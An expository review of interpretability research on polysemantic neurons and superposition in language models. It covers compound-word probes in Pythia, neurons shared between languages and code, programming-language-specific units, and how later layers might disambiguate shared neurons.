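Gurnee and colleagues chose phrases from the thousand most common alphabetical bigrams in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. They dropped every pair in which one word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, because such pairs would be too easy to detect. From the rest, they hand-picked 21 whose meanings clearly differ from the separate words' meanings, including "social security", "prime factors", "living room", "side effects" and "trial court".

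The design called for 10,000 passages per phrase, each 24 tokens long:

| Passage ends with | Example for "social security" | Number |
|---|---|---|
| both words | "social security" | 2,000 |
| the first word and a different second word | "social media" | 4,000 |
| a different first word and the second word | "national security" | 4,000 |

That would make 210,000 passages, but the data set has 167,959, so some phrases evidently had fewer passages than planned. A fifth of the passages are still positive. The probes used the activations at the last token of each passage, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

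The near misses are meant to rule out simpler explanations. A neuron that responds to the word "security" would also respond to "national security", and one that detects only whether the previous token was "social" would also respond to "social media". Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that separated a phrase from its near misses almost perfectly. All of these neurons had higher recall than precision, so they missed the phrase less often than they gave false positives.

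The number of neurons a probe needed for compound words varied surprisingly little with model size, whereas larger models tended to concentrate information about programming languages and facts about people in fewer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that compound words are useful enough for even a small model to learn, and that larger models represent them in a similar way.

A neuron can score highly on this test and still respond to many other phrases. Every passage for "social security" ends with at least one of its two words, so firing for thousands of phrases that contain neither word would not lower the neuron's score. When Gurnee and colleagues ran the neurons on a much wider range of text, they found that the neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated n-grams.

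Gurnee and colleagues also show that unrelated n-grams activate neuron 0 in layer 1 of all seven models. Neurons within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so this is a rough check that the pattern is not limited to unusual neurons picked out by the probes. Seven neurons are too few to estimate how common the pattern is.

### Why adding three neurons works

If a neuron fires for thousands of phrases, it is hard to tell from its activation alone which one is present. Gurnee and colleagues showed that several such neurons together can identify a phrase. They took three neurons from the same layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly don't respond to phrases with only one of the two words. Each neuron also responds to other phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from all other token combinations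 they observed. They give similar examples for all 21 phrases, using neurons from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

This works because the three neurons have "social security" in common but differ in what else activates them. Here is an invented example:

| Phrase ending at this token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| another phrase that activates A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
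| another phrase that activates B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| another phrase that activates C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| a phrase that activates A and B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

No single neuron can identify "social security", because each has another phrase that activates it more strongly. But in the first four rows, a threshold of 5 on the neurons' total activation separates "social security" from every other phrase. The network has to avoid cases like the fifth row, where another phrase activates two of the neurons so strongly that the total can't be used to distinguish it from "social security".

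Because the bigrams are mutually exclusive, the total at any token comes from only one of them. If a bigram that activates A and another that activates B could end at the same token, their activations would also add up to 6, causing a false alarm that neither bigram would cause alone. Since that cannot happen, the only requirement is that the three neurons' lists of phrases don't overlap too much.

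The overlap can be small even if the lists are long. Suppose that several neurons all respond to "social security", that each is active at 1% of positions, that the phrase ends at one position in 100,000, and that the neurons' other phrases are unrelated to each other. When one of these neurons is active, the phrase is present only 0.1% of the time. When two are active, it is present about 9% of the time, because both are active by chance for something else at 100 positions in a million, compared with 10 in a million for "social security". Three neurons overlap by chance at only one position in a million, which raises the figure to 91%, and four neurons raise it to 99.9%.

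A later layer could easily read such a total. If the vectors that the three neurons add to the residual stream share a component, its size in the stream is a weighted sum of the three activations, and a later neuron can respond to it. But Gurnee and colleagues computed the total themselves, and they don't report switching these neurons off or tracing what later layers read from them. The experiment shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in this way.

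### Neuron 111 in Pythia 70M

Gurnee and colleagues found neuron 111 firing for many unrelated phrases in 300 million tokens from the Pile's test portion, though it could pass for a detector of "prime factors" if one looked only at the compound-word passages. The German fragment "Schönhe" dominates the neuron's 20 strongest activations across 10 billion tokens of the training portion.

A list of the 20 strongest activations shows a tiny part of what a neuron does. If this neuron fired at one position in a thousand, it would fire 10 million times in 10 billion tokens, so the list would show one activation in 500,000. The list is also far from a random sample, because one string that activates the neuron slightly more strongly than any other can fill all 20 places, however many other strings activate it.

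The probe and the list of top activations both make the neuron look more specialised than it is. The probe's data leaves out the unrelated phrases, and the list leaves out everything below the strongest activations. Seeing how many things a neuron responds to requires looking across its whole range of activation on a lot of varied text, and even then the sample may miss rare triggers.

### Evidence from weights and biases

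Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Their circle construction needs larger weights and more negative biases as the number of features grows, so they multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias in all seven models. Large weights with strongly negative biases were most common in the early layers. Based on this and the toy models, they suggest that roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

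They are cautious about this evidence, partly because the circle has one output unit for every feature. They expect similar weights to help when features outnumber neurons, but the construction doesn't show this. They add that something other than superposition could cause the pattern, and that some kinds of superposition might not produce it, especially for features that are not binary or mutually exclusive.

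The first of these caveats is serious. In the circle, each unit with a large weight vector and a strongly negative bias responds to exactly one feature, so the units that motivated the measurement are monosemantic. A negative bias filters out weak evidence, and a neuron reading a crowded residual stream needs that filter whether it detects one phrase or a thousand. The pattern may therefore show that early neurons respond only to strong evidence, without showing how many phrases each one detects.

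Results from toy models suggest that a negative bias is not a reliable sign that a neuron is shared. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks in which the neurons with negative biases were monosemantic and those with positive biases were polysemantic. Starting training with negative biases also produced highly monosemantic networks.

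Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a similar pattern in real language models. They compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights and looked for neurons that activate on nearly the same inputs as a neuron in the other copies. Depending on the model, about 1% to 5% of neurons met their threshold. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Compared with others in the same layer, they tended to have large weights, strongly negative biases, and rare but strong activations, as expected of monosemantic neurons. The earlier study compared whole layers rather than neurons within a layer, so both results can be true. But large weights and a negative bias cannot show that a particular neuron is polysemantic.

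### Evidence from random axes

Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition if a network's features don't align with its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argued against that explanation by showing that single neurons detected phrases better than random mixtures of neurons did. They took the activations for the compound-word passages in layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B and multiplied them by a random matrix, so that each new coordinate was a random mixture of all 8,192 neurons. Then they trained single-coordinate probes on the 100 most promising neurons and the 100 most promising mixtures, and compared the best 50 of each. They averaged the results over five random matrices.

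One to five neurons usually stood out for each phrase, but the rest of the top 50 also scored well. This is a little like the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, in which a feature often had one main neuron and several weaker ones.

Gurnee and colleagues also increased the number of neurons a probe could use and measured its logistic loss, which depends on how confidently the probe classifies each passage. The loss fell steadily, then abruptly leveled off. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. That number could be larger than the few neurons needed to classify most passages correctly, since later layers benefit from a wide gap between the phrase and other text.

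Gurnee and colleagues think this experiment probably understates how well phrases line up with neurons. The probe only has to distinguish a phrase from others that nearly match it, which is much easier than distinguishing it from every other n-gram. The surrounding words may also help identify the phrase. A passage that ends in "social security" is more likely to mention pensions than one that ends in "national security", and a random mixture of neurons can respond to that difference.

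The test supports one part of the case for superposition, that neurons are better units than random mixtures, but it doesn't show that there are more features than neurons. A layer has 8,192 neurons, so each of the 21 phrases in the experiment could have its own. The evidence that features outnumber neurons is persuasive, but it doesn't include a count of features. It consists of the many other phrases that activate the same neurons, and the argument that a language model has to recognise more phrases and names than it has neurons.

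### Sharing where exclusivity is guaranteed

Gurnee and colleagues explain the heavy sharing of neurons partly by mutual exclusivity, and the three-neuron example shows that this mechanism is sound. But does the sharing they found show that training is more likely to combine features when they are mutually exclusive?

Bigrams cannot show whether mutually exclusive features are more likely to share a neuron, because any two different bigrams are mutually exclusive at a token position. Every pair that shares a neuron will have a lift of 0, even if training assigned bigrams to neurons at random. Detecting a preference would require comparing pairs that differ in how often they occur together, and pairs of bigrams do not differ in this way.

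Bigrams are also rare, binary and easy to detect, which makes it easier for them to share neurons. Every phrase in the experiment has all of these properties, so the results cannot show how much each one contributes.

Reuse may work mostly because the neurons are rarely active. Suppose the three neurons are each active at 1% of positions, and their phrases occur independently instead of excluding each other. Three different phrases, one from each neuron's list, would then activate all three neurons together at about one position in a million, causing a false alarm for "social security". The phrase itself would still be ten times as common. Mutual exclusivity removes these false alarms completely, but the network could tolerate many of them. The benefit of removing them grows if the neurons are active more often. At 5% each, false alarms would occur at 125 positions in a million, about twelve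 times as often as the phrase.

A more informative experiment would include features that can occur together. For example, a model might represent both "this token completes *social security*" and "this passage is about an election" at the same position. If such pairs shared neurons less often than two bigrams with the same frequencies, exclusivity would be a likely reason, provided the features were also equally easy to detect. Gurnee and colleagues did not make this comparison for their compound words. They did show that early neurons are heavily shared among features that can never occur together.

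### Larger and newer models

Early-layer neurons in some larger models are more specialised. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is active whenever its value is above zero. They counted how many different tokens were needed to account for 95% of a neuron's activations, instead of looking at the strongest activations. In the first half of the network, that number fell as models grew, and in the largest models a substantial share of the neurons needed only one to five tokens.

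Some of these neurons fire almost every time one of their tokens appears and almost never otherwise, whatever the earlier text. The largest model has 5,351 such token detectors. Most detect several forms of the same word, such as "school", "School" and "schools", so they are not polysemantic. Voita and colleagues found that larger models have more specialised neurons, and that this also holds for sequences of two and three tokens. Many early-layer neurons stayed inactive throughout more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model.

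Single tokens are as mutually exclusive as bigrams, yet these models give some tokens their own neurons while leaving other neurons idle. This suggests that exclusivity alone doesn't make networks combine features. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have to represent a limited number of simple patterns, so a model with more neurons can reserve some for particular patterns. On that view, exclusivity lets features share a neuron with little interference, but how much a network shares also depends on how many spare neurons it has.

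However, their method may miss some sharing because it counts triggering tokens in only about 5 million tokens of text, far fewer than Gurnee and colleagues used for neuron 111. Some of the inactive neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the 5-million-token sample. The 95% rule can also miss responses to rare phrases. If a neuron's usual word occurs once in 5,000 tokens, the neuron could respond to an unrelated phrase that occurs once in 100,000 and still be classified as a detector for the word. Small differences in model design can matter too. The OPT model with 350 million parameters, which applies normalisation at a different point from the others, had no inactive neurons and showed no comparable specialisation.

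As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the compound-word experiment on newer models. Kamoda and colleagues extended the work on detokenization in 2025, but they studied attention in GPT-2. *NeuronScope* describes a newer example of a neuron with several apparent meanings, in layer 5 of a Llama model. One group of texts that activate it contains common words with altered spellings, and another contains unusual runs of vowels or consonants. The two properties can easily occur in the same word, so this neuron is not shared by mutually exclusive features. It may not even be polysemantic, since both groups could count as odd spelling.

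In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer with bounded units and trained it to make them easy to interpret. Single units came to represent token-level features, while abstract features were spread over many units. The model performed about as well as a conventional one. A network can therefore represent simple features without much sharing, but this is weak evidence about ordinary models because they lack the special units and training objective.

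*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, April 2026) also raises the question of how much of the measured sharing involves unrelated features. Ait Hou and Hwa compared MLP activations for 407 words with several meanings in nine models, the largest being Llama 2 70B. They paired sentences in which the same word had different meanings, such as a river bank and a financial bank, and sentences in which different words had the same meaning. In every model, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same-word pairs and 0.076 for the synonym pairs.

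As with "die" in English and German, a neuron that fires for both meanings of "bank" may only be detecting the string. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the extra similarity from sharing a word rather than a meaning, as a fraction of the full range between unrelated pairs and pairs that shared both. In GPT-2 this fraction fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the problem is greatest in the early layers, where the n-gram neurons are. When they adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for the effect of shared words, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a conservative estimate.

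The near misses in the compound-word experiment partly address this problem, because a neuron that detected only the string "security" would have failed. They do not cover the other phrases that activate the same neurons, and some of those phrases may share a token. However, a shared word form cannot plausibly explain neuron 111's responses, because "prime factors", "International Coven" and the "he" in "Schönhe" have no word in common.

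## Neurons shared between languages, programming languages and document genres

Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) rarely appear together, but a request can contain a Korean search term. They are therefore less strictly exclusive than two different phrases of the same length, which can never end at the same token. Researchers have seen neurons respond to several contexts that rarely overlap, but they have less evidence about what those neurons do in each context.

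### The Korean and HTTP neuron

One neuron in a small transformer studied by Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The model has a single layer with 512 ReLU neurons in its MLP and was trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile. A companion article, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, describes the neuron as active in "many unrelated contexts" and says that one neuron's activation can mean different things in different contexts.

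Bricken and colleagues use the neuron to illustrate polysemanticity, alongside a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to both cats and cars. They don't say how they chose it, so the example shows that such neurons exist but not how common they are among the 512 neurons.

The blind interpretability ratings used examples sampled evenly from 11 equal intervals between zero and each neuron's maximum activation, rather than relying on the strongest activations. They covered 412 intervals from 162 neurons and dictionary features. This sampling matters for neurons shared between contexts because one context can fill a list of the strongest activations, as a German fragment nearly did for neuron 111 in Pythia 70M.

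The description of the neuron that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, citations and dialogue is one sentence long. It omits each context's share of the activations and which tokens activate the neuron within each context. The tokens matter because citations, dialogue and HTTP requests all contain a lot of punctuation. If the neuron fired mostly on colons and quotation marks, those three contexts would have something in common.

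### Dictionary features and the neurons they use

Bricken and colleagues split the layer's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second small network that learns to rebuild the 512 activations from a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. It approximates the activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total of the f_i, so only a few features are active at once. The main dictionary has 4,096 features and learned from the activations at 8 billion tokens. For a single neuron j, the same equation becomes

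x_j ≈ b_j + Σ_i f_i d_ij

A neuron therefore splits into the features with large positive values of d_ij. Bricken and colleagues don't list those features for the Korean and HTTP neuron, but Anthropic names HTTP requests among the things the dictionary represents separately. The layer as a whole can therefore distinguish at least this one of the four contexts from the others, even though the neuron alone cannot.

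In their detailed analyses, they start with a feature and look for the neuron most like it. They chose four features whose contexts are easy to identify from the characters in the text.

| Dictionary feature | Most correlated neuron | What activates that neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 489 | several non-English languages, with very little Arabic |
| Hebrew script | 489 | the same mixture |
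| base64 | 470 | base64, code, HTML labels and parts of URLs |
| DNA sequences | 67 | mostly text other than DNA |

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the dictionary feature for Arabic is active. No single neuron is nearly as specific. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic for only one neuron, whose other examples were 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The Arabic feature has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. So the model detects Arabic through a combination of neurons that mostly respond to other things.

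This is good evidence that features from different languages use the same neurons. The idea that they do so because the languages rarely occur together is a conjecture. Bricken and colleagues note that this rarity makes languages natural candidates for superposition, but they don't test whether features from different languages share neurons more than other features do.

Neuron 489 is the mixed-language neuron that might instead represent a single feature, "this is not English". Many of the tokens it makes more likely are Russian or Korean, while Arabic tokens get only a slight boost on average, which would fit either reading. Its correlation with the Hebrew feature is just 0.1.

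Neuron 470 is weaker evidence of reuse, because code, HTML and URLs often appear in the same file and are all text written for machines. The neuron raises the probability of filename endings more than that of base64 tokens. Neuron 67 looks more like reuse, since little else resembles a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, but Bricken and colleagues describe only the small part of its activity that comes from DNA.

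In a replication published alongside their paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda trained a sparse autoencoder on another one-layer model. He found that 4% of the features each corresponded closely to a single neuron, another 4% each corresponded to two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread across more. If most features use many neurons, each neuron must contribute to many features, so the Korean and HTTP neuron probably responds in more than four contexts.

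In a more anecdotal case from the same dictionary work, Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* reports that neuron 407 contributes most to the feature for the word "God". According to an AI-written summary, this neuron fires mainly on non-English text, especially accented letters, and sometimes on HTML tags. That would be a case of reuse, but the blog's author suspects that the summary is meaningless.

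The number of features that share a neuron also depends on the size of the dictionary. Base64 has one feature in a dictionary of 512 features, three in the dictionary of 4,096, and more in one of 16,384. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different kinds of text, such as mathematics or physics.

These features show how document genres can share neurons mainly because their features make similar predictions, rather than because they are mutually exclusive. The two features are close to mutually exclusive, since a given "the" is rarely in both a topology paper and a machine learning paper. But a noun phrase usually follows in both cases, so the features make nearly the same predictions. Features with similar predictions have similar directions and so use many of the same neurons. Bricken and colleagues suspect that this similarity explains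 the clustering of features better than any tendency to be active together does.

### Shared concepts and reuse

A neuron that is active in two contexts may represent the same concept in both, or it may represent unrelated features. Only the second case would support the idea that unrelated features can share a neuron because their contexts are mutually exclusive.

Studies that sort neurons by language usually measure how active each neuron is in each language. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, describe an early method of this kind, which Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024 for natural languages. It has the name Language Activation Probability Entropy, or LAPE. For each neuron, one finds the probability p_i that it is active in language i, divides by the sum over all languages to get q_i, and computes the entropy

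H = −Σ_i q_i ln q_i

Low entropy means that most of the neuron's activity occurs in one or a few languages. With five languages, H ranges from 0 for a neuron active in only one to ln 5, about 1.61, for a neuron equally active in all of them.

Here are four invented neurons:

| What activates the neuron | Python | JavaScript | Java | C++ | Go | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "def" in Python | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
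| the start of a loop, in two languages | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| "self" in Python and "===" in JavaScript | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| the end of a line, in any language | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.61 |

The second neuron represents a shared concept and the third is a case of reuse, but their activation rates and entropies are identical, so finer measurements of how often they fire would not distinguish them. One has to look at which tokens activate each neuron within each language. Parallel texts are useful for this, since a neuron for a shared concept should fire at corresponding places in two versions of the same program. One also has to check how each neuron affects the model's predictions, because a neuron might recognise different patterns in two languages and still serve the same purpose in both.

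Activity alone doesn't show that a neuron learned a function during training. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their trained model and fitted a new dictionary. Some of the resulting features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as code or LaTeX. Code and prose contain different tokens, so they produce different activations even in a shuffled network.

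Comparing separately trained models gives weak evidence of reuse. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed. They matched each dictionary feature with the most similar feature in the other model, and did the same for neurons. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. If neurons mostly grouped contexts by a useful shared concept, we would expect the same groupings to recur more often. However, these medians do not show whether any particular neuron is reused.

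### Neurons sorted by programming language

Programming languages should be a good place to look for reuse because a code file usually has one main language, but most of them share features such as loops, functions and variables, which makes reuse harder to study. Yin and colleagues studied C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Their figures for neurons include units in the attention layers as well as MLP neurons.

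Yin and colleagues first tried LAPE on the Llama model, where it assigned 0.75% of the units to a single language each. To test the assignments, they set the activations of each language's units to zero and had the model write programs for HumanEval-X, a benchmark with the same 164 problems in each language. They measured the share of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed all the tests. Switching off the Python units lowered this score by 7.7% for Python and by 36.4% for JavaScript. Switching off the JavaScript units raised the JavaScript score by 15.2%. They conclude that the units LAPE identifies are not reliably specific to one language. They think that keywords such as "for" and "while", along with variable names that recur across languages, distort the entropy.

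Their own method also considers whether a unit affects the model's predictions. For unit n and language L, they average the following product over samples of code:

|a_n| × |∂Loss/∂a_n|

The first factor is the unit's activation, and the second is how sensitive the loss is to a small change in that activation. Their product roughly estimates how much the loss would change if the activation were zero. The researchers discarded units with low scores in every language, kept those whose highest score was at least 1.5 times their second highest, and took the top 1% of what remained. They also selected a separate set of units that were highly active in all five languages.

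The new groups were much more specific. These are the changes in the Llama model's scores for four of them, relative to the scores in the first row:

| Units switched off | Number | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 47.6% solved | 49.4% solved | 46.3% solved | 34.8% solved | 40.9% solved |
| C++ | 2,290 | −85.9% | −35.8% | +3.9% | −28.1% | −23.9% |
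| Java | 1,008 | −9.0% | −44.4% | −2.6% | +1.6% | +11.9% |
| Python | 4,656 | −38.5% | −25.9% | −82.9% | −22.8% | −77.6% |
| Go | 315 | −19.2% | 0.0% | −3.9% | −87.7% | +7.5% |

Removing 315 units cut the number of Go problems the model solved from 57 to 7, but its performance in Java and Python stayed about the same.

Some of the losses in other languages are no larger than those caused by switching off random units. Switching off 2,290 random units lowered the Go score by 29.8% and the JavaScript score by 38.8%, more than switching off the C++ units did. Two losses are clearly larger than in the random controls. Switching off the C++ units lowered the Java score by 35.8%, compared with 14.8% for random units, and switching off the Python units lowered the JavaScript score by 77.6%, compared with 8.9% for random units.

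Yin and colleagues attribute the link between C++ and Java to their similar syntax, which would make it a case of shared concepts. They also found the link in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where switching off the C++ units reduced Java performance by 23.8%. The link between Python and JavaScript is harder to explain this way. Both are scripting languages, but switching off the Python units in the Qwen model reduced JavaScript performance by only 1.2%. Yin and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or training data may be the reason.

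Neither link supports reuse or rules it out. Switching off a unit that did one job in C++ and an unrelated one in Java would also harm performance in both languages. The experiment also switches off whole groups, so the losses could come from different units. Some of the 2,290 might matter only for C++, while others matter for Java as well. The selection rule allows this, since a unit that scores 3 in C++ and 2 in Java still counts as a C++ unit.

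When Yin and colleagues switched off the 12,087 units that were highly active in all five languages, the Llama model solved no problems. Switching off the same number of random units lowered its scores by 54% to 77%. Yin and colleagues interpret the 12,087 units as the basis for programming constructs common to all languages. Shared concepts are a more plausible explanation than thousands of units that each have five unrelated roles. But some of these units may be needed to process any text, and a benchmark of programming problems cannot distinguish the loss of that general ability from the loss of knowledge about code.

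The sorting leaves out the units that are most informative about reuse. A unit that mattered equally for Python and Go, and not at all for the other languages, would fail the 1.5 test and would not be active in all five languages. Studies designed to find neurons for a single context also miss such units, even when they find very clear single-context neurons. For example, *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

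A second experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests which layers are most likely to contain shared concepts. They averaged the model's internal vectors over each program and compared versions of the same program in different languages. In the Llama model, the versions were most alike around layers 8 to 15, and a linear classifier was worst at recovering each token's grammatical role at layer 9. The middle layers thus seem to represent what a program does more than how it is written in a particular language. If so, a neuron in these layers that is active in several programming languages is more likely to represent a shared concept than one near the input. However, the averages describe whole layers, so they don't show whether any single neuron represents a shared concept.

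### Separating a neuron's explanations by context

*NeuronScope* splits an individual neuron's behaviour into several explanations. First, GPT-4o reads passages that strongly activate the neuron and drafts broad descriptions of what they have in common. It then breaks the drafts into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, and each group becomes one explanation. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each explanation up to five times, keeping the version from which another model can best predict the neuron's activations.

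The system doesn't label contexts, but its explanations often imply them. The last column below infers the context from the wording for four neurons in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Neuron | What activates it, according to *NeuronScope* | Implied context |
|---|---|---|
| 6025 | access to fields; keywords such as "Select"; function names and parameters | code |
| 8893 | plus signs in lists of code changes; "#" in Python comments; faulty or unfinished code | code |
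| 10873 | parts of domain names; brand names made of two words; names in camel case | web addresses, prose and code |
| 12085 | "Rolla", a town in Missouri; towns known for an institution; any town | any text about places |

Neuron 10873 is the only one of the four whose explanations clearly cross contexts, and they seem to share one concept, words run together without a space. Examples are "homedepot" in a web address, "RealEstate" in a company's name and a camel-case variable in a program. Neuron 8893's several explanations all involve code. A plus sign that marks an added line and a "#" that starts a comment are different tokens, so they can't occupy the same position, but they appear side by side whenever someone adds a comment to a Python file.

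Assigning contexts using the text itself would be more reliable. One could label every activating passage by language and genre, match it to the explanation that best predicts the activation there, and count the contexts in which each explanation appears. An explanation that appears in both Korean and English would suggest a shared concept. Two unrelated explanations, one found only in Korean and the other only in HTTP requests, would suggest reuse.

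The number of explanations for a neuron is a poor guide to how many unrelated features it has. *NeuronScope* found about 4.5 to 5.5 explanations per neuron in the Llama model, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, but many of them overlap. For example, neuron 12085 may have only one feature, because any town known for an institution is also a town. The process can also lose features. An early draft for neuron 8893 mentioned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", which also occur outside code, but none of the final explanations mentions them.

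The choice of neurons and text also limits what these results show about contexts. *NeuronScope* analysed the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and these neurons may be unusually broad. It considered only passages that activate them strongly, so it could miss a context that produces weaker activations. One of its two text collections, FineWeb, is in English, which leaves little chance of finding a neuron shared between English and Korean.

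The evidence for reuse across contexts consists of examples. None of these studies measured whether features that share a neuron come from different contexts more often than they would by chance, and chance alone would produce many mixtures. Suppose that a model's features are divided equally among ten contexts and that a neuron receives four of them at random. The probability that all four come from different contexts is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. With twenty contexts it is about 73%. We would therefore expect to find neurons like the one for citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean even if mutual exclusivity had no effect on how training assigns features to neurons.

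## How later layers tell which feature a shared neuron stands for

A neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests can produce the same output for either. The network has stored these as two separate features only if later layers can use other information to tell them apart.

Gurnee and colleagues give a thought experiment in which 100 neurons each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. They suppose that the residual stream already contains information about whether the text is code or a novel. When one of these neurons fires, later layers would combine its output with that information, so the same activation might mean the start of a loop in a Python file and a jealous rival in a novel. Gurnee and colleagues did not observe such a layer, and they say only that they can imagine efficient ways for a network to disambiguate the features.

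### Combining a shared neuron with its context

The context has to be available by the layer that interprets the shared neuron. It can be computed after the shared neuron, because the residual stream carries the outputs of both. For example, layer 4 could combine the outputs of a shared neuron in layer 1 and a context neuron in layer 3, as long as nothing in between has overwritten either signal.

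Let s be 1 when the shared neuron is on, and let c be 1 when the text is Python. A later neuron can then combine them with the same threshold that detects a two-token phrase, ReLU(s + c − 1):

| Shared neuron s | Python signal c | What is present | ReLU(s + c − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | neither feature, in a novel | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | the romance feature | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | neither feature, in Python | 0 |
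| 1 | 1 | the Python feature | 1 |

A second neuron could recover the romance feature by computing ReLU(s + r − 1), where s is the shared neuron's activation and r is 1 in romance novels. If all text were either Python or romance, ReLU(s − c) would also work, where c is 1 in Python code. With other kinds of text, ReLU(s − c) would also be positive whenever that text activated the shared neuron.

This works only if the contexts are close to mutually exclusive. If a Python file contains a page of a novel as test data and both context signals are on, both later neurons output 1 whenever s is 1.

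Activations that vary in strength cause a further problem. If the romance feature drives s up to 2, the Python neuron computes ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1, which is a false alarm. A larger weight M on the context prevents this:

ReLU(s + Mc − M)

If M is at least as large as the highest value of s, the output is 0 when c is 0 and s when c is 1. But the context signal now has to be more accurate. With M = 3 and c = 0.9, the neuron outputs ReLU(s − 0.3), and with c = 0.5 it outputs ReLU(s − 1.5), which removes most ordinary activations. A model whose context signal for French is still at an intermediate value would therefore have trouble reading its shared neurons.

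If every feature needed its own later neuron, 100 neurons shared by 200 features would require 200 more to interpret them, and sharing would save little. A network can avoid some of these extra neurons by adding the context as an input to neurons that already do something else with the feature. It may also be able to share the interpreting neurons among features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives a construction in which one layer computes the logical AND of many pairs of features with fewer neurons than there are pairs.

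### Routes that need less machinery

A network can also identify a feature by adding several neurons that have only that feature in common, as in the "social security" example. This needs no context signal, so it can work in the earliest layers, but each feature has to activate several neurons, while in the thought experiment each activates only one. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that one could view the Python feature as a combination of its neuron and the context. On that view, the context signal replaces the other neurons in the sum, and a hundred features can use the same signal.

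Sometimes the network could simply leave the ambiguity in place. Suppose that a shared neuron adds 3 to the logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) of some Python tokens and some romance words. In a Python file, the romance words are the wrong ones. If their combined probability would otherwise be p, and the next token is not one of them, raising their logits by 3 increases the loss by

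ln(1 + p(e³ − 1))

This is about 0.17 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) when p is 1%, and about 0.00002 nats when p is one in a million. So if the context already makes romance words very unlikely, the wrong reading adds almost nothing to the loss. The network still needs the context, but it doesn't have to combine it with each shared neuron separately, because one signal that lowers the probability of romance words limits the harm from misreading any of them.

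This only covers what the shared neuron contributes directly to the output. A later neuron that reads it would still respond to both features.

No one appears to have tested this argument on a shared neuron, but Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested something close to it in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer on English text and code, then calculated the direct weights between its tokens, internal features and outputs. They estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions and, for a sample of the weights, whether each one raised or lowered the loss.

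The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the model make that continuation so unlikely that the weight has about a thousandth of the effect of the most influential weights from "IN". One feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest output weights favour Arabic-script tokens, but they too have little effect on the predictions.

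Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Some harmful weights have a noticeable effect, so the rest of the model does not always suppress the wrong tokens. Turner and colleagues studied weights rather than neurons with two meanings. Their results support the idea that promoting a wrong token does little harm when the context rules that token out, but they don't show how often networks rely on this to share neurons.

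### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Trained models contain context signals. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons dedicated to contexts because a feature such as "this text is French" is useful enough to justify a whole neuron and is harder to store in superposition than a feature for a phrase.

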